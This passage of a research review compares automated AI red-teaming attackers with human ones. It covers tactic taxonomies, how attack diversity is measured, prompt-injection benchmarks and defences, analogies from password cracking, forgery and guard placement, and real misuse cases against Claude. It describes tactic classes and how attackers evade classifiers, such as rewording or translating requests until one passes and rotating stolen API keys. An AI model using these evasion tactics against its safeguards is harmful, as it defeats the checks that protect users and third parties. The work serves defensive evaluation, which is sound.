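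Speed has changed the most. Anvil took a day or two to get results that took people weeks, and a developer with a release date can't wait for a bounty to finish. An automated attacker is now the better choice for testing before a release, even if the bounty hunters of 2026 could have done much more with better pay and access to classifier scores.

The comparison between people and programs is also becoming harder to define. The experts in the cyber test used helper models, and those looking for hidden reasoning sent about one request a second, so nobody in either group was working unaided. A skilled person directing Anvil would probably do better than Anvil alone, since people in the biology bounties used some kinds of strategy that Anvil never found.

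## Do simulated attackers use the same tactics as people?

Suppose the shop's red-teamer and its attack program now achieve the same four of the five objectives, so both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. But the red-teamer succeeded each time by posing as a member of staff, while the program did so by translating its request into another language. The shop studies only the program's attacks and trains the chatbot to refuse translated requests.

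| | Red-teamer | Program |
|---|---|---|
| ASR per objective before the fix | 80% | 80% |
| ASR per objective after the fix | 80% | 0% |

The two attackers had found different weaknesses, so the fix stopped only one of them. A program can succeed as often as people do, even on each individual objective, and still behave differently.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, make a similar argument about prompt injection. One working tactic is enough to break a target, so a test that leaves tactics out may make the target look more robust than it is. They cite an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker. When the attacker was restricted to one tactic, faking the structure of a conversation, the model held out in only 36%, so the unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that tactic.

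### Fifty-four strategies

Anthropic compared the tactics of people and Anvil, its automated attacker, in the biology tests where Anvil had won nearly every comparison. According to 智东西, researchers sampled attack records from both, and Claude described the attacks and grouped them into 54 strategies.

| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher on 21 |
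| Only people | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Only Anvil | 6 | Median 0.65 |

People used 48 attack strategies and Anvil used 36. They had 30 in common, which is 63% of the people's strategies and 83% of Anvil's. Anvil usually had more success with each one it used.

The 18 strategies that Anvil missed matter even though their scores were mostly low, because a developer needs to know about the best of them. The low scores may also be due to the people who tried these strategies. Anvil scored higher than people did on most of the shared strategies, so it might have done better with these 18 too. Anthropic could test this by giving them to Anvil as opening strategies.

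Anvil may have begun here with openings that researchers had suggested, such as spreading a request over several messages or asking in a foreign language. If so, some of the 30 shared strategies came from people, and the overlap overstates how many human strategies Anvil finds by itself.

The counts are also approximate, because a human expert might have split one of Claude's strategies into three or merged several into one. A sample may also miss strategies that are in the full records. If 1% of Anvil's attacks used some strategy, a random sample of 100 would miss it 37% of the time. The broad pattern, a large overlap with more variety among human attackers, is more reliable than the figure of 18.

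### How researchers measure diversity

One common method measures how much an attacker's texts differ from one another. A language model turns each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The researcher then averages the distance between embeddings over all pairs of attacks. This takes little compute and doesn't require a list of tactics, but an attacker can raise the average with superficial edits.

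The alternative is to sort the attacks by tactic. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy of prompt injections with six classes, such as social engineering and obfuscation, which divide into 34 techniques. An attacker's technique coverage is the share of these techniques that succeed at least once. Coverage counts a technique once however often it appears, so they also calculate the Jaccard distance between pairs of successful attacks:

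distance = 1 − (techniques both attacks use) / (techniques either attack uses)

If one attack uses urgency and a claim of authority, and another uses a language switch and a claim of authority, they share one of three techniques, so the distance between them is 2/3.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) presents an automated attacker whose test cases match the diversity of human-made benchmarks across 314 categories of risk. This is diversity of topic rather than of tactics, since a program could cover all 314 categories with a single tactic.

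An attacker's attack success rate (ASR) is a poor predictor of how many techniques it covers. Damianakis and Psounis ran several attackers against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with everyday tools. Two of them, Climbing the Hill and PIMiner, had trained or built a library of strategies beforehand. Their own attacker, AutoPI, needs no training and can either refine one known attack or work through the whole taxonomy.

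| Attacker | Scenarios achieved with similar computing power | Techniques that succeeded (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, whole taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority. The most varied attacker in the table achieved the fewest scenarios.

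Counting techniques favors AutoPI, because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure them. When the researchers compared equal numbers of successful attacks, its lead over PIMiner shrank, with 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4. Measured by embeddings, PIMiner's attacks were at least as varied over the full set of scenarios. AutoPI's two modes can be compared more fairly, since they share a model and a taxonomy. With 529 attempts each, refining one attack succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, and working through the taxonomy succeeded in 42.9% with 31.

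The choice of measure also affects which defence looks best. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests with another red-teaming system, ASPIRE, in which PIGuard lowered the attack success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting did. But MELON eliminated more of the distinct vulnerabilities than PIGuard (18.8% versus 12.5%).

### Why successful attackers repeat themselves

Training an attacker to succeed can make its attacks less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for success, while the target learned to resist it. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests after each update, then compared the average distance between the attacks' embeddings with the average for the untrained attacker.

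By the end of each of three runs, the attacker had kept only 61% to 63% of its original diversity, while its first-attempt success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity first rose well above its starting level, so an early check would have missed the later decline. Tava chose when to stop training after seeing intermediate results, which may slightly exaggerate the decline.

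A reward for success is the same whether an attacker repeats an old trick or finds a new one. Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Wallace and colleagues say they want GPT-Red to produce diverse attacks, even for the same goal, so that a defender can learn from one attacker instead of many specialised ones.

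Rewarding simulated attackers for variety has had mixed results. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) described a trade-off between success and diversity in earlier methods and proposed giving the attacker many different goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), rewarding attacks that differed from a reference set slightly lowered success on the kinds of task used in training but raised it on others. With some settings, the reward made training collapse.

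### More attacks, weaker defence

Repetition matters most when a developer trains a model on the attacks that worked. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by a team from three universities, including Waterloo in Canada. Two automated attackers attacked the same small model across 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each attacker's collection of attacks and tested both versions with three attacks that neither version had been trained on.

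| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks achieved | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Highest ASR against the retrained model | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They think both attackers kept reusing tricks that worked. Each attacker had a check meant to force variety, but the checks compared wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

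The final test had only 40 tasks, so the difference, 19 successes against 11, could be partly luck. The researchers had also picked tasks that simple attacks had already achieved against the unprotected model, so neither figure estimates an ordinary success rate. Repetition explains why thousands of extra attacks might not help, but it is a weaker explanation of why they would hurt. Perhaps the model learned to recognise a few patterns so well that it relied on them. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from another study, in which training on extra attacks that clustered around two templates raised the ASR of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

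The Waterloo team also built PIPETTE, a system that rewards an attacker for succeeding with a technique it hasn't used before. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained with it. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. But PIPETTE also trains the agent to check each action against the user's request, so the models' resistance can't be attributed to more varied attacks alone.

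### What people do

HackerOne lists encoded messages, role-play, harmless substitutes for suspicious words and prompt injection among the more successful tactics people used against Anthropic's classifiers in the 2025 public challenge. Automated attackers use all of these too, so people are more likely to differ from them in how they choose and combine tactics.

In developing their taxonomy, Damianakis and Psounis found that injections in curated collections typically combine three techniques from two classes. AutoPI tries one technique at a time, so its attacks can differ from those in the collections even when it covers nearly the whole taxonomy. They also found that obfuscation, social engineering and fake structure were far more common in attacks against a live defence than in the curated collections. A program that copies old examples may therefore use a different mix of tactics from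 attackers facing a live defence.

Interviews can show why people choose a tactic, which attack records rarely do. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attack language models and identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The interviewees worked largely by hand, borrowed ideas from one another and often attacked models out of curiosity or for fun. A curious person may drop a trick once it works and look for another, whereas a reward for success encourages a program to repeat it. But the study defines red-teaming as a non-malicious activity, so its account of motives may not apply to criminals.

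Public collections of jailbreaks are closer to ordinary misuse. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that had appeared online over about a year. Many were variants of one another, and 28 user accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. So people repeat themselves too, and someone who copies a prompt may add nothing to it. But these collections contain only what people chose to share, and an attacker with a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it private.

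People and programs may also differ in how conspicuous their attacks are. The *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), from the security organisation OWASP, compares two ways of using AI against live cybersecurity targets. Autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while attacks that a person guided could be quieter. Attackers needed less expertise with either approach, but they still needed some.

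OWASP's comparison is about using AI to attack other systems, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. But Anvil's behaviour fits the description. In its cybersecurity tests, Anvil often kept rewording or translating a request until a version got past the classifier. 智东西 reports that more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five such attempts in a row. A company that watches for this pattern could catch an attacker like Anvil early and still miss a person who sends a few well-chosen messages.

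### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Developers also use language models to play ordinary users, for instance to test a customer-service agent. Researchers can compare these simulated users with large collections of real conversations, which are much easier to get than records of real attacks.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues tested 24 user simulators on coding and writing tasks (*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, 2026). They took 5,000 real conversations for each task, gave each simulator the same goals as the real users, and had a language model describe how each real and simulated user behaved. They clustered the descriptions and compared how often the two groups fell into each cluster.

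A simulator has low recall if it misses things that real users do, and low precision if it does things they rarely do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the simulators closest to real users, had both problems on the coding task. It missed the terse, businesslike manner of many real users, and it added enthusiasm, thanks and farewells.

The gap between simulated and real users was large for every simulator. On a scale where zero means identical behaviour, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.246 on coding, compared with 0.028 for a second group of real users with similar goals. A simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones at least 90% of the time. Many simulators resembled one another, so testing with several may add little variety. Combining two that behaved differently sometimes helped slightly.

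The gap nearly disappeared when Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, because both groups discussed the same subjects in similar words. Automated ratings can also mislead. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model scored simulated users higher on quality than the reference conversations (0.851 against 0.772), partly because the simulated conversations were longer and more cooperative.

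These differences can change a test's result. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators volunteered information and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while general-purpose models playing users revealed much more.

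Some simulators imitate real users better than others. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares how real and simulated users respond when an assistant challenges or endorses their stated opinion. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, because it responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude-based ones reacted much more like real users.

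These numbers don't apply directly to attackers. Ordinary users want the assistant's help and have little reason to hide their aims. Developers also build simulated users to resemble people, but they build automated attackers to succeed, whether or not they resemble people. Still, some of the same habits could affect an attack. A model that states its whole aim in the first message gives a filter more evidence than a person who reveals it gradually. A monitoring system trained on polite, wordy attackers might also miss terse ones.

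Mehri and colleagues' methods are more useful here than their numbers. By their measures, Anvil had a recall of 63% and a precision of 83% in the 54-strategy comparison, counting each strategy once. Whether 63% is low depends on how much tactics vary from person to person, which is why Mehri and colleagues also compared real users with other real users. Anthropic could do the same by splitting the human testers into two random groups and counting the strategies they share. If each group used only about 63% of the other's strategies, Anvil would resemble the human testers at least as closely as they resemble one another.

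## What did older fields of security find when they checked simulated attackers against people?

Security researchers used stand-ins for attackers long before chatbots existed. They run cracking software against a password to judge its strength. They ask volunteers to forge someone's handwriting to test a lock that recognises it. They calculate where a clever attacker would strike an airport to decide where to place guards. Researchers in all three fields have checked these stand-ins against people.

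### Password crackers

Websites usually store a scrambled version of each password. A thief who steals the file of scrambled passwords can guess a password, scramble the guess in the same way and see whether the two versions match. The thief does this on their own computers, so the website can't lock the account after ten wrong guesses. Researchers therefore rate a password by its guess number, the number of guesses a particular program makes before reaching it. The rating is useful only if the program guesses about as well as a real thief would.

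In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (2015), Ur, Segreti and colleagues tested that assumption on 13,345 passwords. They hired analysts from KoreLogic, a company that runs a password-cracking contest, and compared the analysts' results with those of four programs. Crowdworkers had created the passwords for earlier studies. Leaked passwords would have spoiled the test because the analysts would already have seen most of them.

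Two of the programs, Hashcat and John the Ripper, take a long list of words and leaked passwords and alter each entry by fixed rules, such as adding digits. The other two learn from leaked passwords how people tend to construct their passwords.

The share of passwords that a cracking tool guessed depended heavily on its settings. On a set of passwords that had to mix capital and small letters, digits and symbols, Hashcat guessed about 2% with its default rules before it ran out of guesses, and 30% with rules from a professional password auditor. Better rules raised John the Ripper's share from under 3% to 29%. Ur and colleagues cite eight earlier studies that had relied on untuned tools, and those studies probably made passwords look much stronger than they were.

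KoreLogic's analysts guessed 44% of the same set within 100 trillion guesses, and no single program matched that. But Ur and colleagues also counted a password as guessed once any of the four programs had reached it. By this combined measure, the programs had guessed over 40% after 10 trillion guesses. The analysts attacked two other sets as well, and on none of the three did they do much better than the combined programs. Often they did worse. (Someone who runs four programs makes up to four times as many guesses, but a factor of four hardly matters on a scale that runs into the trillions.)

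Combining programs helps because they miss different passwords. John the Ripper reached "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st guess. One of the pattern-learning programs never reached it, because it splits passwords wherever letters change to digits or symbols and so couldn't detect the disguised word. Of the passwords that either program guessed, 51% had guess numbers that differed more than tenfold between the two. A single program is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular password is safe. But once Ur and colleagues had configured the four programs well, they all gave similar results for comparisons between whole sets of passwords, such as those made under different rules.

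The analysts' advantage came late. On passwords of at least 12 characters, all four programs outperformed the analysts for the first 10 trillion guesses. Then an analyst looked at the passwords KoreLogic had already cracked and wrote new rules, and the success rate jumped in all three sets. The analysts were most useful for adapting to this particular collection of passwords, which the programs couldn't do. For the two sets of longer passwords, Ur and colleagues also gave the analysts help that the programs lacked, by letting them study half of the passwords before they attacked the other half.

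Guess numbers also leave out the time and hardware that guessing takes. Hashcat made a quadrillion guesses in three days on a $500 graphics card, while the slowest program took three days on a $10,000 server to make 10 billion, so two programs with equal guess numbers can differ 100,000-fold in the time they take. Speed matters to defenders too. *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) proposed using neural networks to guess passwords, partly because existing methods were either inaccurate or far too large and slow to check a password on the user's own device.

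### Forged handwriting

To open a handwriting lock, the user writes a phrase on a tablet, and the lock compares the shape and timing of the strokes with earlier samples. The lock can wrongly accept a forgery or reject the real user. A more tolerant setting accepts more forgeries but rejects the real user less often. Engineers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the two mistakes are equally common, so a lower rate means a more accurate lock.

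*Biometric Authentication Revisited* (Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti, 2006) measured how this rate depends on the forger. The study collected 11,038 handwriting samples from 50 people, who wrote two-word phrases and later tried to forge one another's. The authentication system checked 36 features of each sample and accepted the writer if few enough were out of range.

| Forger | Equal error rate |
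|---|---|
| Nobody: other people's ordinary writing of the same phrase | 5.5% |
| Untrained people who had seen a picture of the writing | 6.0% |
| Untrained people who had seen a replay of the pen's movements | 7.9% |
| Selected and trained people | 20.6% |
| An algorithm | 27.4% |

The first row shows the most common test at the time, although nobody in it was trying to forge anything. Trying to forge without training made little difference. At some settings, untrained forgers did worse than people with a similar style who were writing normally, apparently because concentrating on the forgery made their writing unnatural.

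The trained forgers were nine people who had done better than average in the earlier rounds. In a session of about two hours, the researchers explained what such locks measure, assigned each forger a style of writing that suited them, and let them replay their attempts next to the original. The forgers also got an unusually large share of easy victims, but correcting for this lowered the rate only from 20.6% to 20.0%.

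The table understates the danger to a developer who tests with weak forgers. A developer who tested with the untrained people with replays would have allowed seven features to be out of range, because the two kinds of error were equal at that setting. The trained forgers' 20.6% applies to a stricter setting, which allows only four. They must do at least as well at seven, because every forgery that passes the stricter setting also passes the more lenient one. At seven, the nine forgers' acceptance rates rose by 18 to 47 percentage points between their untrained and trained attempts, depending on the style of writing. A developer who tests with weak forgers would therefore underestimate how often better forgers succeed and also choose a setting that those forgers can exploit.

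ASIS's *Forgers Born Not Made* (2005), however, reports that Robert Radley, a British document examiner, had 25 beginners practise forging three signatures and saw no large improvement. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Radley's beginners practised on paper, whereas the nine forgers knew what the lock measured and could compare their pen movements with the victim's. The judges also differed, and Ballard and colleagues say they don't know whether their forgeries would fool a human examiner.

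Their algorithm cut the victim's other writing into pieces of one or two letters, joined them into the required phrase, and filled the gaps with timing typical of people who write in the same style. It used fewer than seven samples of the victim's writing on average. It beat the trained forgers even though it attacked everyone, not mainly the easy victims. But the algorithm had recordings of the victim's pen movements in other phrases, while the forgers had seen the victim write the phrase itself.

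In a follow-up study, *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics*, Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose replaced the recordings with pictures of the victim's writing, such as an attacker might find in discarded notes. The algorithm estimated the timing from other people's handwriting. It was still nearly as effective as the best human forgers and substantially better than the average one. It wasn't fully automatic, since four volunteers had to trace the pictures first.

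In the same study, one skilled forger wrote a single phrase 106 times before being satisfied, and another replayed the original 40 times. The forgers never learned whether the lock would have accepted an attempt, so a forger with a copy of the lock to practise on might do better still. Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose (2007), in *Forgery Quality and Its Implications for Behavioral Biometric Security*, call the usual assumption that forgers are barely motivated "too optimistic and even dangerous".

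Which people did the forging mattered more here than whether a person or a machine did it. Untrained and trained forgers differed by at least about 13 percentage points, while trained forgers and the algorithm differed by about 7. A developer who reads that human testers failed to break a system therefore needs to know how the organisers chose the testers, what they taught them and how long the testers worked.

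### Guards and the perfectly rational attacker

The usual stand-ins for human attackers were too weak in tests of password and handwriting security. Planners who place guards made theirs too strong by assuming an attacker who never makes a mistake.

In a security game, a defender has too few guards for all the places that need one, so the guards' positions vary at random. The attacker learns how likely each place is to have a guard and then picks one place to attack. Los Angeles International Airport, which has eight terminals, has used a planning system based on such a game. If place i has a guard with probability x_i, and the attacker gets a reward R_i when there is no guard and a penalty P_i (a negative number) when there is one, attacking it is worth on average:

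U_i = x_i P_i + (1 − x_i) R_i

For example, a place with a reward of 8, a penalty of −3 and a 59% chance of a guard is worth 1.51 points. A perfectly rational attacker always picks the place with the highest U. In the quantal response model, which comes from economics, the attacker usually picks good options but sometimes picks worse ones, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of attacking place i is:

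q_i = e^(λU_i) / Σ_k e^(λU_k)

λ sets how rational the attacker is. At zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker's choices approach perfect rationality. If λ is 0.55 and one place is worth one point more than another, the attacker is 1.7 times as likely to choose the more valuable place.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, built guard plans on this model and found that the plans beat the leading method when people played the attacker. An extended study, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, gives the details. Crowdworkers played an online game with eight gates and three guards. They saw each gate's reward, penalty and chance of being guarded, and earned a cent per point. The researchers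 estimated λ at 0.55 from the choices of 80 people, then had new players attack guard plans based on different assumptions about the attacker.

One of the games shows what went wrong with the perfectly rational attacker. The plan made every gate worth almost exactly 1 point. Such an attacker has no preference among equally good gates, and the planning method assumes that ties go the defender's way. Here that meant gate 2, where the defender would gain 5.8 points on average. Only 11% of players chose gate 2. The most popular choice, with 27%, was gate 8, which had no guard at all and so paid a certain 1 point. The players' choices imply these average results for the defender:

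| Attacker the plan assumes | Defender's average points |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | −0.2 |
| Always picks the gate that is worst for the defender | −0.2 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 1.4 |

So in this game, a plan that assumed a perfectly rational attacker did no better than one that ignored what the attacker wanted. In six of the seven games in the main experiment, the quantal response plans beat the plan that assumed perfect rationality by a statistically significant margin.

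Quantal response was no better than the perfectly rational model at predicting which gate a given player would choose. Both models favor the gate with the highest U, and 67% of players chose a different one. Quantal response was better at predicting how choices would spread over the gates, which the defender needs to know to divide the guards. The researchers also tried prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and dislike losses. Plans based on it generally did worse than those based on quantal response, so a simulated attacker based on human psychology won't necessarily behave like a real person.

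Quantal response was soon beaten by a method that doesn't try to predict the attacker at all. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from the best choice, and it did better across more than 100 games, even after researchers had refitted λ with plenty of data. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded with a better model of people. They kept the formula for q but replaced λU with a simple weighted sum, whose weights they fitted to the choices of 33 people:

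−9.85 x_i + 0.37 R_i + 0.15 P_i

These weights describe someone who cares mostly about getting caught. An extra ten percentage points of guard cover makes a gate about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen, relative to the others, while one extra point of reward makes it only about 1.4 times more likely. The new model's predictions fitted the players' choices in 51% of 100 test games, compared with 8% for the original. Nguyen and colleagues then tested plans based on it against MATCH in 22 games:

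| Players | New model clearly better | No clear difference | MATCH clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Crowdworkers, 24 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Crowdworkers, 24 gates, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were somewhat more rational than the crowdworkers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. Against these experts, the plan for a perfectly rational attacker did worse than the new model's plan in all 22 games, and clearly worse in 19. The new model's smaller lead over MATCH may mean that weights fitted to crowdworkers suit experts less well. It may also reflect the smaller sample, since only 27 experts played each game, compared with at least 45 crowdworkers, and smaller samples produce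 fewer clear differences.

The advantage seems to come from knowing how people choose, whatever the planning method. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same weights and tuned it, the new model's lead among crowdworkers shrank to five games to three.

### What carries over to AI

Ur and colleagues' combined measure is the easiest idea to adopt. A developer could run several well-tuned automated attackers and count an objective as achieved if any of them achieves it. The combined success rate should be closer to that of skilled people than any single attacker's attack success rate (ASR) is, because different attackers find different weaknesses.

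Unlike a password guess, which is either right or wrong, most attacks on AI need a judge who can be mistaken. Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes add up across several attackers, as they do over repeated attempts, so someone has to check the successes by hand before the combined total means much.

A stolen password also stays the same however often the thief guesses, and each program has one fixed guess number for it. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a jailbreak that worked once can fail later. The developer can also change the chatbot or ban the attacker halfway through. An ASR is therefore an estimate for one version of a product under one set of rules.

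Any match between simulated attackers and people may not last either. In the security games, the old weights became less useful when the number of gates rose from 8 to 24, even though the rules and the kind of player stayed the same. A new model changes much more for its attackers. If a developer finds that an automated attacker does about as well as expert red-teamers against one model, the comparison probably needs repeating for the next.

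Quantal response itself is harder to transfer to jailbreaking. The players chose from a short list of gates and knew what each was worth. A jailbreaker rarely knows how likely a tactic is to work and can invent new tactics at any time, so there is no complete list to assign probabilities to. Quantal response might still help with narrower questions, such as which of a company's AI agents an attacker would try first.

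The games do show that planning for the strongest imaginable attacker isn't always safest. This applies when protection is limited, so that guarding one place leaves another open. For example, suppose a company has a few human reviewers for suspicious conversations. If it assigns them all to the tactics its best automated attacker uses most, it may miss a cruder tactic that many human attackers use. The problem doesn't arise if a safeguard can also block the cruder tactic without extra resources.

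None of these experiments included a criminal. KoreLogic's analysts worked under contract, the forgers competed for small prizes, and Nguyen and colleagues describe their intelligence experts as proxies for real adversaries. Ur and colleagues checked that their passwords were realistic by running the programs on 30,000 real passwords leaked from two websites, and got similar results. They had no such check on whether the analysts resembled real attackers, because criminals don't publish how many guesses they need to crack each password.

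## Do red-team results predict attacks on deployed systems?

Anyone who uses a commercial AI model for a crime leaves a record with the model's developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) draws on such records to describe operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included spies, criminals, propagandists and activists. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical of misuse.

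Most of the cases involve two attacks. The attacker first has to get Claude to cooperate, then uses it against someone else, such as a company with valuable data. The published results are mostly about the second attack. For example, one French-speaking hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations, which is a success rate of at least a third against the organisations' security, not against Claude's safeguards.

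### How real attackers differ from testers

A red-teamer has to achieve the objective the organiser set, but a real attacker can settle for something else that serves their purpose. The operator of a pro-Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to prompt security action against them. Claude refused, so the operator switched to a story based on anonymous sources. This would count as a failure in a test with a fixed objective, even though the operator still got something to publish.

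The same person can be both a tester and a criminal. One attacker, whom Anthropic linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. The attacker presumably used the same skills in both jobs, although the motive and the rules differed.

Real attackers can also be patient. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, saved their target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions so that their AI agents could resume a campaign from where it had stopped. Some of the agents kept working while the operators were away. Most automated attackers in published tests start over with each objective and stop after a fixed number of attempts.

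Real attackers risk a ban or prosecution, unlike testers, who have permission. Stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account, remove much of that risk. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and rotated them, which hid the traffic among the owners' own requests. If the developer blocks a stolen key, the customer loses access, but the attacker loses only one of many keys. So tests with bans switched off, including some by UK AISI, exaggerate what an attacker with a single account could do, but exaggerate much less for an attacker with a supply of stolen keys.

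A tester attacks the target specified in the contract, but a real attacker can often pick an easier one. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, sent 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave a harmful and usable reply to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model was below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. If a developer cuts its rate from 15% to 1%, an attacker who can do the job with the open model is barely affected. The improvement matters more when only the closed model is capable enough for the attack.

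Attackers can also choose among victims. A Russian-speaking criminal found one way into an AI company's systems and repeated it, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in four days. If such an attack had a 5% chance of succeeding against each company, independently of the others, it would have a 79% chance of succeeding against at least one. But the criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, which only one company had, and all of them failed.

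### Familiar attacks at a lower price

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations. Oathout and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

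By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals and hacktivists working in a similar way. They used stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws, and none of their operations depended on an entirely new technique. But some break-ins took only two or three hours, and one person could handle dozens of victims at once.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found the same combination outside Anthropic's records. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency found AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited weren't new. Many used attack programs built for red-teaming, which they ran on open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also considers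 AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed and scale.

These findings make an attack success rate (ASR) less informative by itself, because it doesn't measure how many attacks people will attempt. If a developer halves the ASR while cheaper tools increase the number of attempts tenfold, successful attacks increase fivefold.

AI agents also make human skill a poorer guide to danger. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over the previous year or so. High-risk users differed from low-risk users in how well they organised AI agents to do the work, and no longer in technical skill. A red-team exercise that recruits people for their personal hacking skill may therefore miss some of the most dangerous attackers.

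All of this evidence comes from attackers who were caught. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detection method in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse right after it replies. Anthropic started using it in June 2026 and found large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed.

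### Replayed attacks, Anvil and live traffic

The most direct comparison between red-team results and real attacks concerns hidden reasoning, which some companies try to extract from Claude in order to train their own models. As Anthropic improved the classifiers that protect this reasoning, it measured them in three ways. It replayed a fixed set of attacks, let its automated attacker Anvil adapt to the new defences, and recorded how often extraction succeeded in real API requests. 智东西 reports the results:

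| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Successful extraction in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in live traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Anvil also needed about three times as many requests as before to get substantial leaks from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All the measures improved together, so the tests at least predicted the direction of change in live traffic.

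The replayed attacks were much worse at predicting the size of the improvement. The miss rate on them fell almost 80-fold. The same reduction would have brought extraction from Opus 5 down to about 0.2%, but it fell only to 8.1%, presumably because real attackers stopped sending the attacks that no longer worked. A developer who relied on the replay test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

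Anvil's results are harder to convert into a forecast. If needing three times as many requests means a third of the success rate, Opus 5 would have dropped to about 6%, which is close to the real figure. However, Anvil's figures are for Opus 5.5, so this check compares two different models. Fable 5.1 would have dropped to about 11%, but the real figure was 0%. One good match and one bad one can't establish whether Anvil's effort predicts real success.

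These figures also don't prove that better classifiers caused the improvement. Anthropic warned that it had strengthened other defences during the same period, so the decline in live traffic isn't all due to work with Anvil. In October 2026, Anthropic estimated that new methods had cut the amount of data these companies harvested by about 90% to 99%. Some attackers may also have switched to an easier model, which would change the rate even if the classifiers had stayed the same.

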